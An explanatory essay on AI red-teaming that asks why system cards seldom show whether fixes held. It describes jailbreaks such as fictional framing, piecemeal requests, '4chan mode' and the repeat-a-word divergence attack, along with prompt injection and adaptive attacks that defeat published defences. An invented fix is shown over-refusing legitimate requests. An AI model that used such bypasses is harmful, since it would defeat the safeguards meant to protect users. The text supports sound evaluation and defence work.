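# Why red-teaming reports on language models rarely show whether the problems found were fixed

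## From finding a flaw to releasing the model

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system, by hand or with automated tools, to find its flaws before somebody else exploits them. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to the US military, which used it as early as the 1960s, when a red team modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union and a blue team represented the United States. Computer security specialists adopted the term later. Developers of large language models (systems trained on huge amounts of text, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude) now red-team their own products before and after release.

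A developer usually publishes the results in a system card, sometimes called a model card, which reports on a new model's safety tests and safeguards. The company typically reports that testers found problems and that it mitigated them. Readers often have a much harder time learning how well the mitigations worked and how much risk remained at release.

### Red-teaming, benchmarks and audits

US President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". According to the order, testers often work under controlled conditions, and the system's developer often takes part. The flaws could be harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, or risks from misuse. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (*Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025),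 but researchers still quote the definition.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that the definition covers more than security and does not strictly require an attack. Practitioners have come to use the term more narrowly. After DEF CON 2024, a large hacker conference, the Georgetown research centre CSET (2024) reported that "AI red-teaming" had become shorthand for typing hostile prompts into a language model. The definition also stops at the discovery of a flaw. Feffer and colleagues complained that it left open how to document, report and manage the risks a red team finds, which is most of what readers of a system card want to know.

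Red-teaming is easy to confuse with benchmarking, which gives every model the same fixed set of tasks so that scores can be compared. Red teams adapt to the system in front of them, which lets them reach worst cases that a fixed test would miss, but their results depend heavily on who did the testing. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can all change the outcome significantly. If two companies each report "12 problems found", readers can therefore tell very little from those counts about which model is safer.

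An audit is a formal review of whether an organisation or system complies with a standard, and it can end in a pass, whereas red-teaming has no pass mark of its own. Feffer and colleagues cite an earlier warning that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may share less about the weaknesses they find.

### What counts as a fix

Many of the flaws that red teams look for in language models are jailbreaks: inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A mitigation, or fix, is any change meant to reduce the risk that such a flaw reveals, and a product's safeguards are all its mitigations taken together. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?* catalogues 831 mitigations from 13 earlier frameworks. For following a single flaw, five kinds are enough:

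- Further training: OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, against an automated attacker called GPT-Red so that the model would resist malicious instructions.
- Input and output filters: Anthropic put classifiers on Claude Fable 5 that detect requests about hacking and pass them to a weaker model.
- Monitoring of accounts: AI companies frequently disable accounts that they find engaging in criminal activity.
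- Limits on access: with GPT-5.6, OpenAI planned to reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity and biological capabilities for trusted defenders.
- Delay or refusal of release: OpenAI restricted Astra for an initial period before making it more widely available to its own staff as a coding agent.

Developers rarely decide against releasing a model because of problems found in red-teaming. In the six red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, every team found problems, but no developer decided against release.

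Only further training changes the model itself. The other four change what surrounds it or who can access it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), for example, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A finding about the underlying model can therefore remain true even when a fix works perfectly in the product, so readers need to know which of the two the developer tested to understand a claim that a problem was fixed.

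Filters, account monitoring and access limits also depend on the developer keeping the model on machines it controls. Someone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose numerical parameters are public) can remove the filter code and can often undo the safety training. The developer cannot recall the downloaded copies or make anyone install an improved version.

### One finding, followed through five links

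A justified belief that the released product is safe enough depends on five steps: finding the flaw, fixing it, retesting, judging what remains, and having outsiders check. An invented case shows what each step involves.

Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot that should refuse to write letters impersonating a bank and asking for a customer's password. A tester asks for such a letter as a prop for a stage play, and the chatbot writes it in 14 of 20 attempts. She records the exact wording, the version of the chatbot and the count as her finding. Without the version, nobody can later tell whether a changed result comes from the fix or from an unrelated update. She needs the count because a language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. For the same reason, the organisers of the 2024 DEF CON exercise required participants to show that an input was statistically likely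 to produce a bad output, and did not accept a single bad output as enough.

To fix this, the company trains the chatbot on several hundred theatrical requests of this kind, paired with refusals, and adds an output filter that blocks any letter asking for a password.

To retest the fix, the tester sends her original request 20 more times and gets 20 refusals. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since an attack that still worked one time in ten would produce 20 straight refusals about 12% of the time ($0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$). She then asks for a film script instead of a play and gets the letter once in 20 attempts. When she asks for the letter one paragraph at a time, she gets it in 9 of 20, because the filter never receives a complete letter. This last request is an adaptive attack, one that the attacker has changed in response to the defence.

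The residual risk includes the paragraph-by-paragraph route, the occasional success with film scripts, and any attack nobody thought to try. Someone at the company must now decide whether to release the chatbot. They might release it, reasoning that a fraudster can write such a letter unaided and that account monitoring would catch anyone producing thousands of them, or they might send it back for more work. A threshold set in advance (an acceptance criterion) would constrain the choice. Without one, people with a launch date to meet decide whether a result like 9 in 20 is acceptable. Leading developers' safety policies commonly call for an analysis of residual risk after mitigation, often with red-teaming results as evidence. But, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, there is no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

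Companies give outsiders very different means of checking a fix. Some testers from outside the company get the same version of the model, the log of the finding and some freedom to attack. When OpenAI had the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, look for jailbreaks in its biosecurity safeguards, it supplied unreleased prototypes, model variants without certain guardrails and its internal policy guidance. It also switched off selected safeguards so that the testers could probe the others separately. Other outsiders get only a sentence in a system card. For the invented case, it might read, "Testers elicited fraudulent content through fictional framing, and we have mitigated this." The company could honestly write that if the fix had held against every variation, but it could also write it after retesting only the stage play or not retesting at all.

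### The inference that a system card invites

A reader of such a sentence will almost inevitably infer that testers attacked the model and found problems, that the developer fixed them, and that the remaining risk is therefore acceptable. Each of these steps can be wrong even if the others are right.

| Step | Link it depends on | How it could fail in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Testers attacked the model | Finding | They had one afternoon and tried only short requests |
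| They found problems | Finding | They recorded the easy flaw and missed a worse one |
| The developer fixed them | Fix and retest | Nobody tried anything but the original stage play |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Judgement on what remains | Nobody weighed the 9 successes in 20 |
| An outsider has reason to believe all this | Check by outsiders | The reader has only the company's word |

Even if the first three steps hold, the conclusion also requires a reason to think the search was wide enough that any flaws it missed are few or minor. Bengio, Clare and colleagues warn that finding no risks does not show that the risks are low, because testers often miss bugs, particularly when they have little access or few resources. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists missed vulnerabilities among the weaknesses of red-teaming, and adds that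 red-teaming is particularly difficult when several AI agents interact.

Figures for effort help here, but only with the early steps. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours (hours of computing on specialised chips) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks (ones that work across most or all harmful requests in a domain) in GPT-5.6. That is good evidence of a serious search, but it doesn't show whether any particular fix held.

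Readers can also find a red-teaming report reassuring whatever it says. They may take 30 reported flaws as a sign that the process works and the developer has dealt with them, or take a report of no flaws as a sign that the model is robust. A reader who would be reassured by either result learns little from the actual one, and needs to know what happened between the testing and the release.

Some system cards do supply part of the evidence that problems were fixed. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI bases its claim of greater robustness partly on "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation", a phrase that doesn't by itself show that the fixes worked. But OpenAI also reports that it reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and attacked the model again with its newest automated attackers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026),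 half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker that had not been used in training, which guards against a model that has merely learned to recognise familiar attacks. These jailbreak tests targeted the model without the finished product's classifiers and other safeguards, so they measure only one layer of the defence.

Another result in the card shows an improvement but not whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The outside firm Gray Swan tested whether instructions hidden in material that the model reads, such as a web page, could divert it into harmful actions like stealing data. Over 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5% for Astra, against 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This large drop is decent evidence that something in the new model or its safeguards works. Whether 8.5% is low enough depends on what a successful attack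 can do, how many people will try, and what other defences are in place, so an attack success rate alone cannot settle the question. Six days after release, OpenAI added a caution to the card that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests (tests of whether the model respects restrictions and is honest with users) does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### Three complaints that are often run together

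Critics of red-teaming reports tend to voice several objections in one breath, and the objections call for different remedies.

The bluntest complaint is that developers report nothing. In the invented case, the company would patch the stage-play jailbreak and never mention it. This surely happens, though outsiders can't count the cases. But the complaint is too strong as a description of what the largest companies publish. The Astra card, for example, has more than 40 numbered figures and a dated log of corrections. Where developers do report nothing, the remedy is to require disclosure.

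Another objection is that developers' reports follow no common format. One company might give the success rate of a single attack and another the chance of at least one success in 15, so the same model can look safe by one measure and vulnerable by the other. The organisers at DEF CON in 2024 had no standard definition of a flaw to adopt, so they counted any behaviour that significantly violated the model's own card. OpenAI warns that even its own earlier system cards contain scores that are generally not directly comparable with the newest ones, because its policies, graders and datasets keep changing. An agreed standard for what every report must contain would help.

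The remaining complaint is that outsiders cannot check what developers report. Even if the invented company published the model version, the success rates before and after the fix, and the result of every variation, an outsider could not confirm them without the exact inputs and access to that version, which the company may have replaced within weeks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an earlier update to the *International AI Safety Report*, cite an analysis of 20 organisations that took part in a voluntary international reporting scheme. The analysis found that few of them disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes.

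A law can require companies to publish reports that are still impossible to compare. A good template makes them comparable, but readers must still trust the company's figures. Conversely, a government institute may attack the safeguards with deep access, conclude that a fix holds, and publish nothing, which leaves the public no better informed.

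## What the first case studies said about fixes

In October 2024, Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published a study of how organisations red-team generative AI, what they report, and what they do about the flaws they find. They asked whether red-teaming was a silver bullet or "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them much. They concluded that it is useful, and that companies may well do it effectively in private, but that offering it as the answer to every risk comes close to theatre. They based this partly on how little the public could learn about what happened after a team found a flaw.

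### Six exercises and 104 papers

Feffer and colleagues searched public reports and news stories and found six red-teaming exercises. In five of them, companies tested their own models: Microsoft tested Bing Chat, OpenAI tested GPT-4, DeepMind tested a chatbot built on its Gopher model, and Anthropic tested Claude 1 and Claude 2. The sixth was a public event at the 2023 DEF CON conference, where attendees attacked a variety of models. For each exercise, Feffer and colleagues asked which version the testers attacked, who the testers were, what resources they had, how much of the result became public, and what mitigations followed.

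They also collected 104 research papers by searching scholarly databases for terms such as "red-teaming" and "jailbreak". Of these, 69 dealt only with risks that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that the researchers thought nobody would accept in any context, such as leaks of private data. Another 14 dealt with both, and two with neither. The distinction matters for fixes because a tester can check whether a chatbot still leaks a particular phone number, but two honest testers may disagree about whether a repaired chatbot still produces hate speech.

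Developers published specific examples of harmful output from three of the six exercises. Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks from the Claude 1 exercise, while OpenAI and DeepMind published selections for GPT-4 and Gopher. Developers published no specific examples from the other three. In one of these, Anthropic judged its national security findings too sensitive to publish without a responsible disclosure procedure, which it was still piloting.

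Developers were even vaguer about fixes. They often left out details of their mitigations when the model was publicly available, and no standard existed for reporting the improvements that red-teaming led to. As a result, it was "often difficult to determine if risks identified during red-teaming ...". Feffer and colleagues warned that this could reduce red-teaming to an "approval-stamping process", in which a company gets credit for testing regardless of what it does with the results. They also noticed that developers and researchers mostly mentioned further training as a fix, and rarely mentioned monitoring inputs and outputs or refusing to deploy a model in certain settings.

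### How far each exercise got towards a tested fix

The original documents vary more than these overall findings suggest. Some developers only found flaws and proposed remedies, while one changed its models and then had people attack them again.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proposed fixes for the problems it found but did not carry them out. The researchers used DeepMind's Gopher model to attack a chatbot built on Gopher. The attacking model wrote 500,000 questions, and a classifier (a program trained to sort text into categories) flagged offensive replies to about 3.7% of them, or 18,444. When the researchers trained the attacker by rewarding it for drawing offensive replies, its success rate passed 40%, largely because 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" The chatbot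 also gave 1,709 replies that repeated at least 13 consecutive words of the training data. In a separate test of 100,000 questions, 3,206 replies contained phone numbers, some of which belonged to real people.

Perez and colleagues traced a joke about dyslexic people to the training data, where it appeared 546 times, and noted that DeepMind could delete those copies before training a future model. They also suggested banning certain phrases, blocking phone numbers that are rare in the training data, and adding examples in which the chatbot rejects an offensive premise. But they applied none of these remedies in the paper, so they had no modified chatbot to retest.

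Perez and colleagues present two kinds of training as directions for future work. The first trains the attacker and the chatbot together so that each improves against the other. The second trains the chatbot to make its known bad replies less likely. Feffer and colleagues are slightly inaccurate in describing the first as a concrete mitigation and the second as purely conceptual. Perez and colleagues' more concrete suggestions were the deletions and the blocked phrases.

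DeepMind could have run a simple retest by putting the same 18,444 questions to an altered chatbot and counting the offensive replies again. Outsiders could not, because DeepMind published only examples of the attacks. Still, it would be unfair to fault DeepMind's paper for not fixing the flaws, since it was about finding them.

Anthropic named the kinds of fix it had in mind for Claude 2. Its 2023 post *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety* reports that the company spent more than 150 hours over six months with leading biosecurity experts, who tested whether its model would give out harmful biological information. The model sometimes gave detailed, accurate, expert-level information. Plushcap's third-party summary of the post lists changes to the training process and classifier-based filters among the mitigations Anthropic identified.

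The experts worked through a special interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools that protect Anthropic's public products. That was a sensible way to measure what the model could do, but the results are a poor guide to what a member of the public could have got from Claude. To judge the fixes, a reader would need to know not only which mitigations Anthropic tried but also how often the experts succeeded before and after the changes, with and without the filters.

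OpenAI's documents on GPT-4 at least compare the model before and after further safety training. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. The accompanying *GPT-4 System Card* analysed two versions of the model: GPT-4-early, trained to follow instructions with minimal safety mitigations, and GPT-4-launch, trained further to be more helpful and less harmful. The card often used the early version's behaviour to illustrate a risk, because that version had few mitigations to hide it. An alarming example in the card may therefore come from a model that the public never used.

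OpenAI reported that its mitigations made GPT-4-launch "significantly safer" than GPT-4-early in the areas it had worked on, and that their effectiveness "varies". The comparison is useful, but it covers several changes at once, because between the two versions OpenAI had changed the model's training and added classifiers to its monitoring. If the launch version refuses a request that the early one answered, the mitigations together worked in that instance, but readers can't tell which one was responsible or how weak the least effective one was.

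The experts who attacked GPT-4 for OpenAI tested early versions and, according to OpenAI, precursors of the launch version with mitigations still in development. A precursor is a reasonable stand-in for the finished model, but later changes could have fixed flaws the experts found or introduced ones they had no chance to find. OpenAI said its preparations had reduced the risks but acknowledged that "many risks still remain". It described the release as a balance between minimising risk, enabling good uses and learning from deployment. OpenAI was candid about this judgement, but it gave readers no threshold against which to check the result.

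Anthropic did the most complete work on fixes in the exercise that Feffer and colleagues file under Claude 1. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States to hold conversations with an AI assistant and make it behave badly. At each turn the workers saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. From these choices the researchers trained a second model, a preference model, which scores how harmless a reply is. They then used the scores to build two mitigations:

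- Rejection sampling: the assistant drafts 16 replies, and the system shows only those that the preference model scores as least harmful.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): the developer trains the assistant itself to write replies that the preference model scores highly.

"Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms" compared models that used rejection sampling or RLHF with a plain model and with a simpler mitigation, a prompt containing 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. Crowdworkers attacked all four types at three sizes without knowing which one they were talking to. The paper reports 38,961 attacks, of which 11,852 were aimed at models that used rejection sampling or RLHF. Because the crowdworkers invented new attacks on the changed models, this counts as a retest.

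In earlier work with a fixed set of test prompts, the 14-example prompt had seemed to reduce toxic output. In the retest against live attackers, models given that prompt did little or no better than plain ones. Ganguli and colleagues suggested that the fixed prompts may have been less hostile than a person trying to provoke the assistant. If Anthropic had stopped at the fixed test, it could in good faith have reported a mitigation that did almost nothing against a determined user.

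Rejection sampling made the assistant hardest to attack at every model size, although the researchers thought this was partly because it dodged questions. According to the preference model's scores, RLHF models became steadily harder to attack as they got larger, but the attackers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with size. RLHF had trained the assistant to score well on that same preference model, so the good scores were partly to be expected and would have been more convincing if the attackers' ratings had followed the same trend.

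The attackers' ratings were also not very reliable. Reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations again, and their agreement with the original ratings and with each other was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. With this much disagreement about whether an attack worked, a modest fall in the success rate after a fix could come from differences between raters.

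Ganguli and colleagues reported that the mitigations lowered the average harmfulness of replies but left many harmful ones. They released every crowdworker attack, but they had also found successful attacks that are not in the public dataset. For example, the RLHF model would produce offensive material when asked to enter "4chan mode", after an internet forum known for abusive posts. The researchers described this flaw and said they intended to document more such failures later.

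The models in the paper were experimental and had between 2.7 billion and 52 billion parameters. The results show what these mitigations can do, but they don't replace a test of the Claude 1 that customers used.

Feffer and colleagues record much less about fixes in the two remaining exercises. Microsoft tested Bing Chat in several rounds and used the early results to decide which risks to investigate next. Some of the early work was open-ended exploration of what the underlying model could do, with less emphasis on trying to break it. At DEF CON, each attendee could complete only one short task. Feffer and colleagues found that crowdsourced testers under time pressure tend to go for whatever is easy to break, so harder risks may go untested.

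The table shows what each exercise made public at each step from finding a flaw to an outside check. The entries for Bing Chat and DEF CON follow Feffer and colleagues. A dash means the sources discussed here give no specific information about that step.

| Exercise | Finding | Fix | Retest | Judgement on what remains | Check by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 18,444 failures in the first test; examples published | Proposals only | None | None | Published examples |
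| Claude 1 | 38,961 attacks, all published | Prompt, rejection sampling, RLHF | Fresh attacks on the changed models | Many harmful replies remained; no release decision | Public dataset of attacks |
| GPT-4 | Examples, often from the early version | Further training, classifiers, monitoring | Early version compared with launch version | "Many risks still remain"; release as a balance | Recruited experts, on early versions and precursors |
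| Claude 2 | Some expert-level biological information; details withheld | Training changes and filters, named in general terms | — | — | Biosecurity experts with private access |
| Bing Chat | Several rounds; no examples published | — | — | — | — |
| DEF CON | One short task per attendee; no examples published | — | — | — | Attendees did the attacking |

The first and last columns are the easiest to fill. Companies gave outsiders access mainly to help find flaws. Only two of the six exercises, those on Claude 1 and GPT-4, include a comparison that could be called a retest, and only the Claude 1 paper shows in any detail how well particular fixes held up against new attackers.

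### What happened after researchers reported flaws

Feffer and colleagues also looked at flaws found by people outside the companies. They found that developers' public responses to the many papers on red-teaming and jailbreaks had been "muted and generally mixed". Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, who studied why safety training fails, told OpenAI and Anthropic about the weaknesses they had found, but Feffer and colleagues reported that these mostly persisted.

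A company whose system card doesn't mention a fix may still have made one. But if a published jailbreak still works months later, anyone with an account can see that the company has not stopped it.

The study doesn't specify how many of the reported weaknesses persisted or how often they still worked. A jailbreak that used to work every time and now works once in 50 attempts has technically persisted, even though the developer has made it much less reliable. A company may also have reviewed a flaw and judged it acceptable. Feffer and colleagues point out that researchers routinely test models with the question "how to build a bomb?", although related information is on Wikipedia. If a model answers, its safeguards are brittle, but the answer may add little danger.

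The first case studies included one exception to the general pattern. In 2023 Nasr and co-authors showed that what they called a divergence attack could make ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data. The user asks the chatbot to repeat a single word forever, and after a while it produces other text instead, some of it memorised. The researchers published their paper 90 days after telling OpenAI about the attack. Only after publication did OpenAI update ChatGPT to make the attack less likely to succeed and change its terms of use to forbid such attacks.

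The order of events suggests that publication prompted the changes, but OpenAI may have been working on an update throughout the 90 days. Either way, users spent about three months with a flaw the company knew about, and the public learned of it from the researchers.

The response also shows that a fix can mean several things. An update that stops ChatGPT from repeating a word forever would block the reported attack, but the memorised text would remain in the model, and a different request might still extract it. To know whether OpenAI had solved the larger problem, someone would have to try other ways of extracting training data. The new terms made checking harder for honest outsiders, because the ban on the attack also covers researchers who repeat it to see whether the fix holds, while criminals seeking private data have less reason to follow the terms.

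### What six cases can support

Feffer and colleagues drew their cases from public material. They write that the selection does not reflect the full range of red-teaming in practice because companies disclose too little, and they acknowledge that companies may use other evaluations they never share.

The finding that half of the exercises produced public examples probably makes the industry look more open than it is, since a company that publishes nothing about its red-teaming could not have entered the sample. The finding that specifics of mitigations were often missing reliably describes what the public could learn, but it is weak evidence about what companies did, because a company that didn't describe a fix may have made a good one, a bad one or none.

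None of the six exercises led a developer to decide against release, but it is easy to read too much into this result. The papers behind the Gopher and Claude 1 cases describe experiments on research models, and no launch depended on the outcome. A company that shelved a model after red-teaming would also have had little reason to publish a report, so a search of published reports would tend to miss such decisions. Developers have since restricted or delayed some models, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra.

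Feffer and colleagues also worry that a company's own red team may never recommend blocking a release, because it has a conflict of interest, while outsiders who might recommend it usually have no power to stop the release. This concern doesn't depend on the size of the sample.

A small sample is enough to support the claim that no reporting standard existed. Four companies and the organisers of a public event each disclosed different things in different forms, which would have been unlikely if they had followed a common standard. Companies and civil society groups that wrote to the US standards agency NIST also asked for clearer guidance on red-teaming.

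The six cases date from 2022 and 2023, and some later system cards are better. For instance, OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives success rates for the same attack test on Astra and its predecessor. The GPT-4 documents gave far less information to readers who wanted to follow a particular flaw from discovery to retest.

### Microsoft's account of 100 products

Six published cases might be too few to include a developer that explains its fixes well. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on a much larger sample of more than 80 operations that Microsoft's AI red team had carried out by October 2024. As insiders, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues had access to the kind of private work that Feffer and colleagues could not see.

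The case studies include very little about fixes, probably because the people who wrote them did not do the fixing. According to a note under one of the diagrams, the red team's task is only to identify risks, while the teams that build the products have the resources to develop mitigations. This division of labour is sensible, since testers who also had to repair everything they found would find less. But it means that a red team's report naturally ends before the product team's work begins, so an outsider who wants to know what was fixed also needs an account of that work.

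The paper contains five case studies:

| What the red team tested | What it found or examined | Fix described |
|---|---|---|
| A model that reads images and text | Harmful instructions written on an image often got past its refusals | None |
| A language model linked to speech software | A jailbroken model could run an automated phone-style scam | None |
| A chatbot talking to a distressed user | How it responds to grief or thoughts of self-harm | None |
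| An image generator | Whether it shows bosses and secretaries as particular genders | None |
| A video-processing application | An outdated component could let attackers reach internal systems | Component updated and isolated from the network |

Only one case study includes a fix, and it is also the only one about a conventional software flaw. The video application used an old version of FFmpeg, a common tool for handling video, and an attacker could upload a specially made file to reach resources inside the system. The product team installed a secure version and isolated the component in an environment with no network access. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't describe a retest, but they explain the fix in enough detail for another engineer to understand why it should work. The isolation also limits the damage if the new version has a similar flaw.

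Developers can't fix harmful model output as cleanly. The researchers explain that traditional security flaws can usually be reproduced, and that their causes and severity are usually clear. When a prompt gets a harmful reply from a language model, testers may not know how often it would do so again, why it worked, or which similar prompts would also work. People may also disagree about whether the reply was harmful. These uncertainties also affect the fix, because a developer that doesn't know why an attack worked can't be sure it has removed the cause.

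This partly explains why the case studies lack information about fixes, but it doesn't fully excuse the omission. A developer can't list a corrected component for a model that answers dangerous questions, but it can count how often the model answers them before and after a change. Microsoft's red team had the data for a first count in the image-generator case, where it sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the gender of the people in every picture by hand. Repeating the test after a change would have shown whether the bias had shrunk. The paper includes four of the images but no totals.

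Elsewhere, Bullwinkel and colleagues describe how Microsoft used "break-fix cycles" to make its Phi-3 language models safer. These are repeated rounds of red-teaming and mitigation that continue until the system resists a wide range of attacks. They prefer several rounds to one partly because a mitigation can introduce new risks that only further testing would catch. They give no success rates for the rounds, so readers can't tell how much each one improved the models.

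The researchers come closest to reporting whether a safeguard held when they discuss the related Phi-3.5 models. Microsoft had done the later stages of training, including safety training, only in English. The red team tested the models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, and found that refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well. This check is useful because it tests a mitigation outside the conditions in which the developer built it. The researchers add that languages with less training data still need investigation.

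Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that a company can never finish securing a language model. They say defences against instructions hidden in the material a model reads can reduce the risk but not eliminate it, and the practical aim is to make an attack cost more than it is worth. If they are right, "fixed" is the wrong word for most findings about language models, and a useful report would describe how much harder the attack has become. Their own case studies each list the system, the attacker, the steps of the attack, the weakness and the impact, but the standard headings don't include the mitigation or the result of a retest.

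## What would show that a fix worked

To report how much harder a fix has made an attack, a developer needs one measurement from before the change and one from after. An improvement claim is a statement that a particular mitigation made a particular harm harder to obtain, by a stated amount. To believe one, a reader needs:

- Results for the same attacks before and after the fix, with the same number of attempts and the same way of judging success.
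- The model version in each test, and which safeguards were switched on.
- Results for new attacks of the same kind, which the developer did not use when building the fix.
- Results from attackers who could respond to the fix, with their budget of time or attempts.
- The share of legitimate requests that the product refuses before and after. A chatbot that refuses everything would pass every other test on this list.

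### An invented before-and-after test

Suppose testers have reported 50 different attacks on the invented company's chatbot, the one that wrote fraudulent bank letters. (All the numbers here are invented.) The company reruns all 50 on the current version, and 40 succeed. The other ten fail, although they worked for the testers who reported them.

The company then trains the chatbot on the reported attacks, updates its filter and runs the same 50 again. This time 2 succeed. In its system card, the company writes that it cut the attack success rate from 80% to 4%.

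Suppose a company trains its chatbot to refuse a set of attacks, and a tester then rewrites each attack, keeping the request but changing the wording and the pretext. Of 50 new variations, 35 succeed against the old version and 30 against the fixed one. On attacks the company did not train on, the success rate falls from 70% to 60%, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

Next, two skilled testers spend an afternoon on each of the 50 requests, revising their approach after every refusal. Finally, the company sends the chatbot 200 ordinary requests from bank staff who want help with real letters to customers.

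| Invented test | Old version | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| 50 reported attacks that succeed | 40 (80%) | 2 (4%) |
| 50 fresh variations that succeed | 35 (70%) | 30 (60%) |
| 50 requests that skilled testers get answered in an afternoon | 49 (98%) | 46 (92%) |
| 200 legitimate requests that the chatbot refuses | 4 (2%) | 38 (19%) |

Judged on all four rows, the fix looks poor. It barely slows anyone who is willing to rephrase, and it gets in the way of nearly a fifth of the bank's own staff. The 4% mostly measures how well the chatbot learned the attacks it was trained on.

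The 4% does have some value, because someone who copies a reported jailbreak word for word will now usually fail. But a fraudster who tried five of the 50 variations at random would fail with all five less than 1% of the time.

The "before" column matters for the variations too. If the company had published only that 60% of fresh variations succeed after the fix, a reader could not tell whether the fix had done nothing or had lowered the rate from 100%.

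### Rates that look comparable and are not

Even two honestly reported attack success rates for the same system can differ for reasons unrelated to a fix. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing such rates. The rates must estimate quantities that can be meaningfully compared, and each must measure its quantity accurately. The paper draws an analogy to medicine, where nobody would call a new treatment better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one.

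Jailbreak studies do make comparisons like that. In one that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, a new attack method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an established method on 31%. But the new method got 392 answers to each request and needed only one to be harmful, while the established method got a single answer. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 392 is

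$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98.$$

The team reran part of the study under 49 settings of the model. The success rate for a single answer stayed around 20% in all but the most random settings. The chance of at least one success in 49 tries varied much more, so this way of counting had produced much of the apparent effect.

A developer could accidentally make a fix look effective by changing how it counts successes. Suppose an attack works on 5% of attempts both before and after a useless fix. If the old test counted the attack as successful when any of 50 attempts worked, and the new test counts each attempt separately, the reported success rate falls from 92% to 5%.

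The judge can cause the same trouble. Usually a program decides whether each answer was harmful, and it makes mistakes. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the rate that a developer should expect to observe is

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge correctly flags and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the observed rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if, say, the judge flags 90% of harmful and 30% of harmless answers from one system, but 76% and 16% from the other.

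This applies to fixes because safety training often changes how a model writes as well as what it discloses. If the new version's refusals are longer or more discursive, the judge may misclassify them at a different rate. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system, which for a fix would mean the old and new versions.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the score on hateful content fell from 0.943 for the previous model to 0.868, where 1 would mean no violations. OpenAI investigated and found that the lower score came from requests to translate text containing such content, which its policies allow. Readers would not know this without the investigation and the footnote reporting it.

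### Defences retested by attackers who adapt

Since 2025, several teams have retested defences that did well in their developers' own tests, this time with attacks adapted to each defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did this for 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose defences of different kinds: extra instructions to the model, further training, separate filters, and hidden checks that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. The developers of most of the 12 had reported attack success rates near zero.

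For each defence, Nasr and colleagues kept close to the original test set-up and picked the attack they thought most likely to work. In some attacks, a program repeatedly proposed an input, scored the result and revised the input. The team also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they hadn't merely fooled the automatic scorer.

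Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The most resistant of four filters let through 71% of attacks. On a selected subset of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded every time. A company that retests a fix only with automated attacks may therefore miss routes that people would find.

Other teams have reached similar results. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and colleagues tested eight published defences against instructions hidden in outside material and got past each of them more than half the time. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) attacked JBShield, a detector that looks for signs of a jailbreak in a model's internal activity. Its developers had reported no successful attacks in some settings, but Derya and Sunar's attacks succeeded 46.2% of the time on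 average, and recalibrating the detector did not stop them. They then built a replacement and attacked it too, with full knowledge of how it worked.

| Defence | Earlier result | Under adaptive attack | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions that mark trusted text or repeat the user's request (two defences) | Attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time | Above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Meta SecAlign, which trains the model to resist hidden instructions | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
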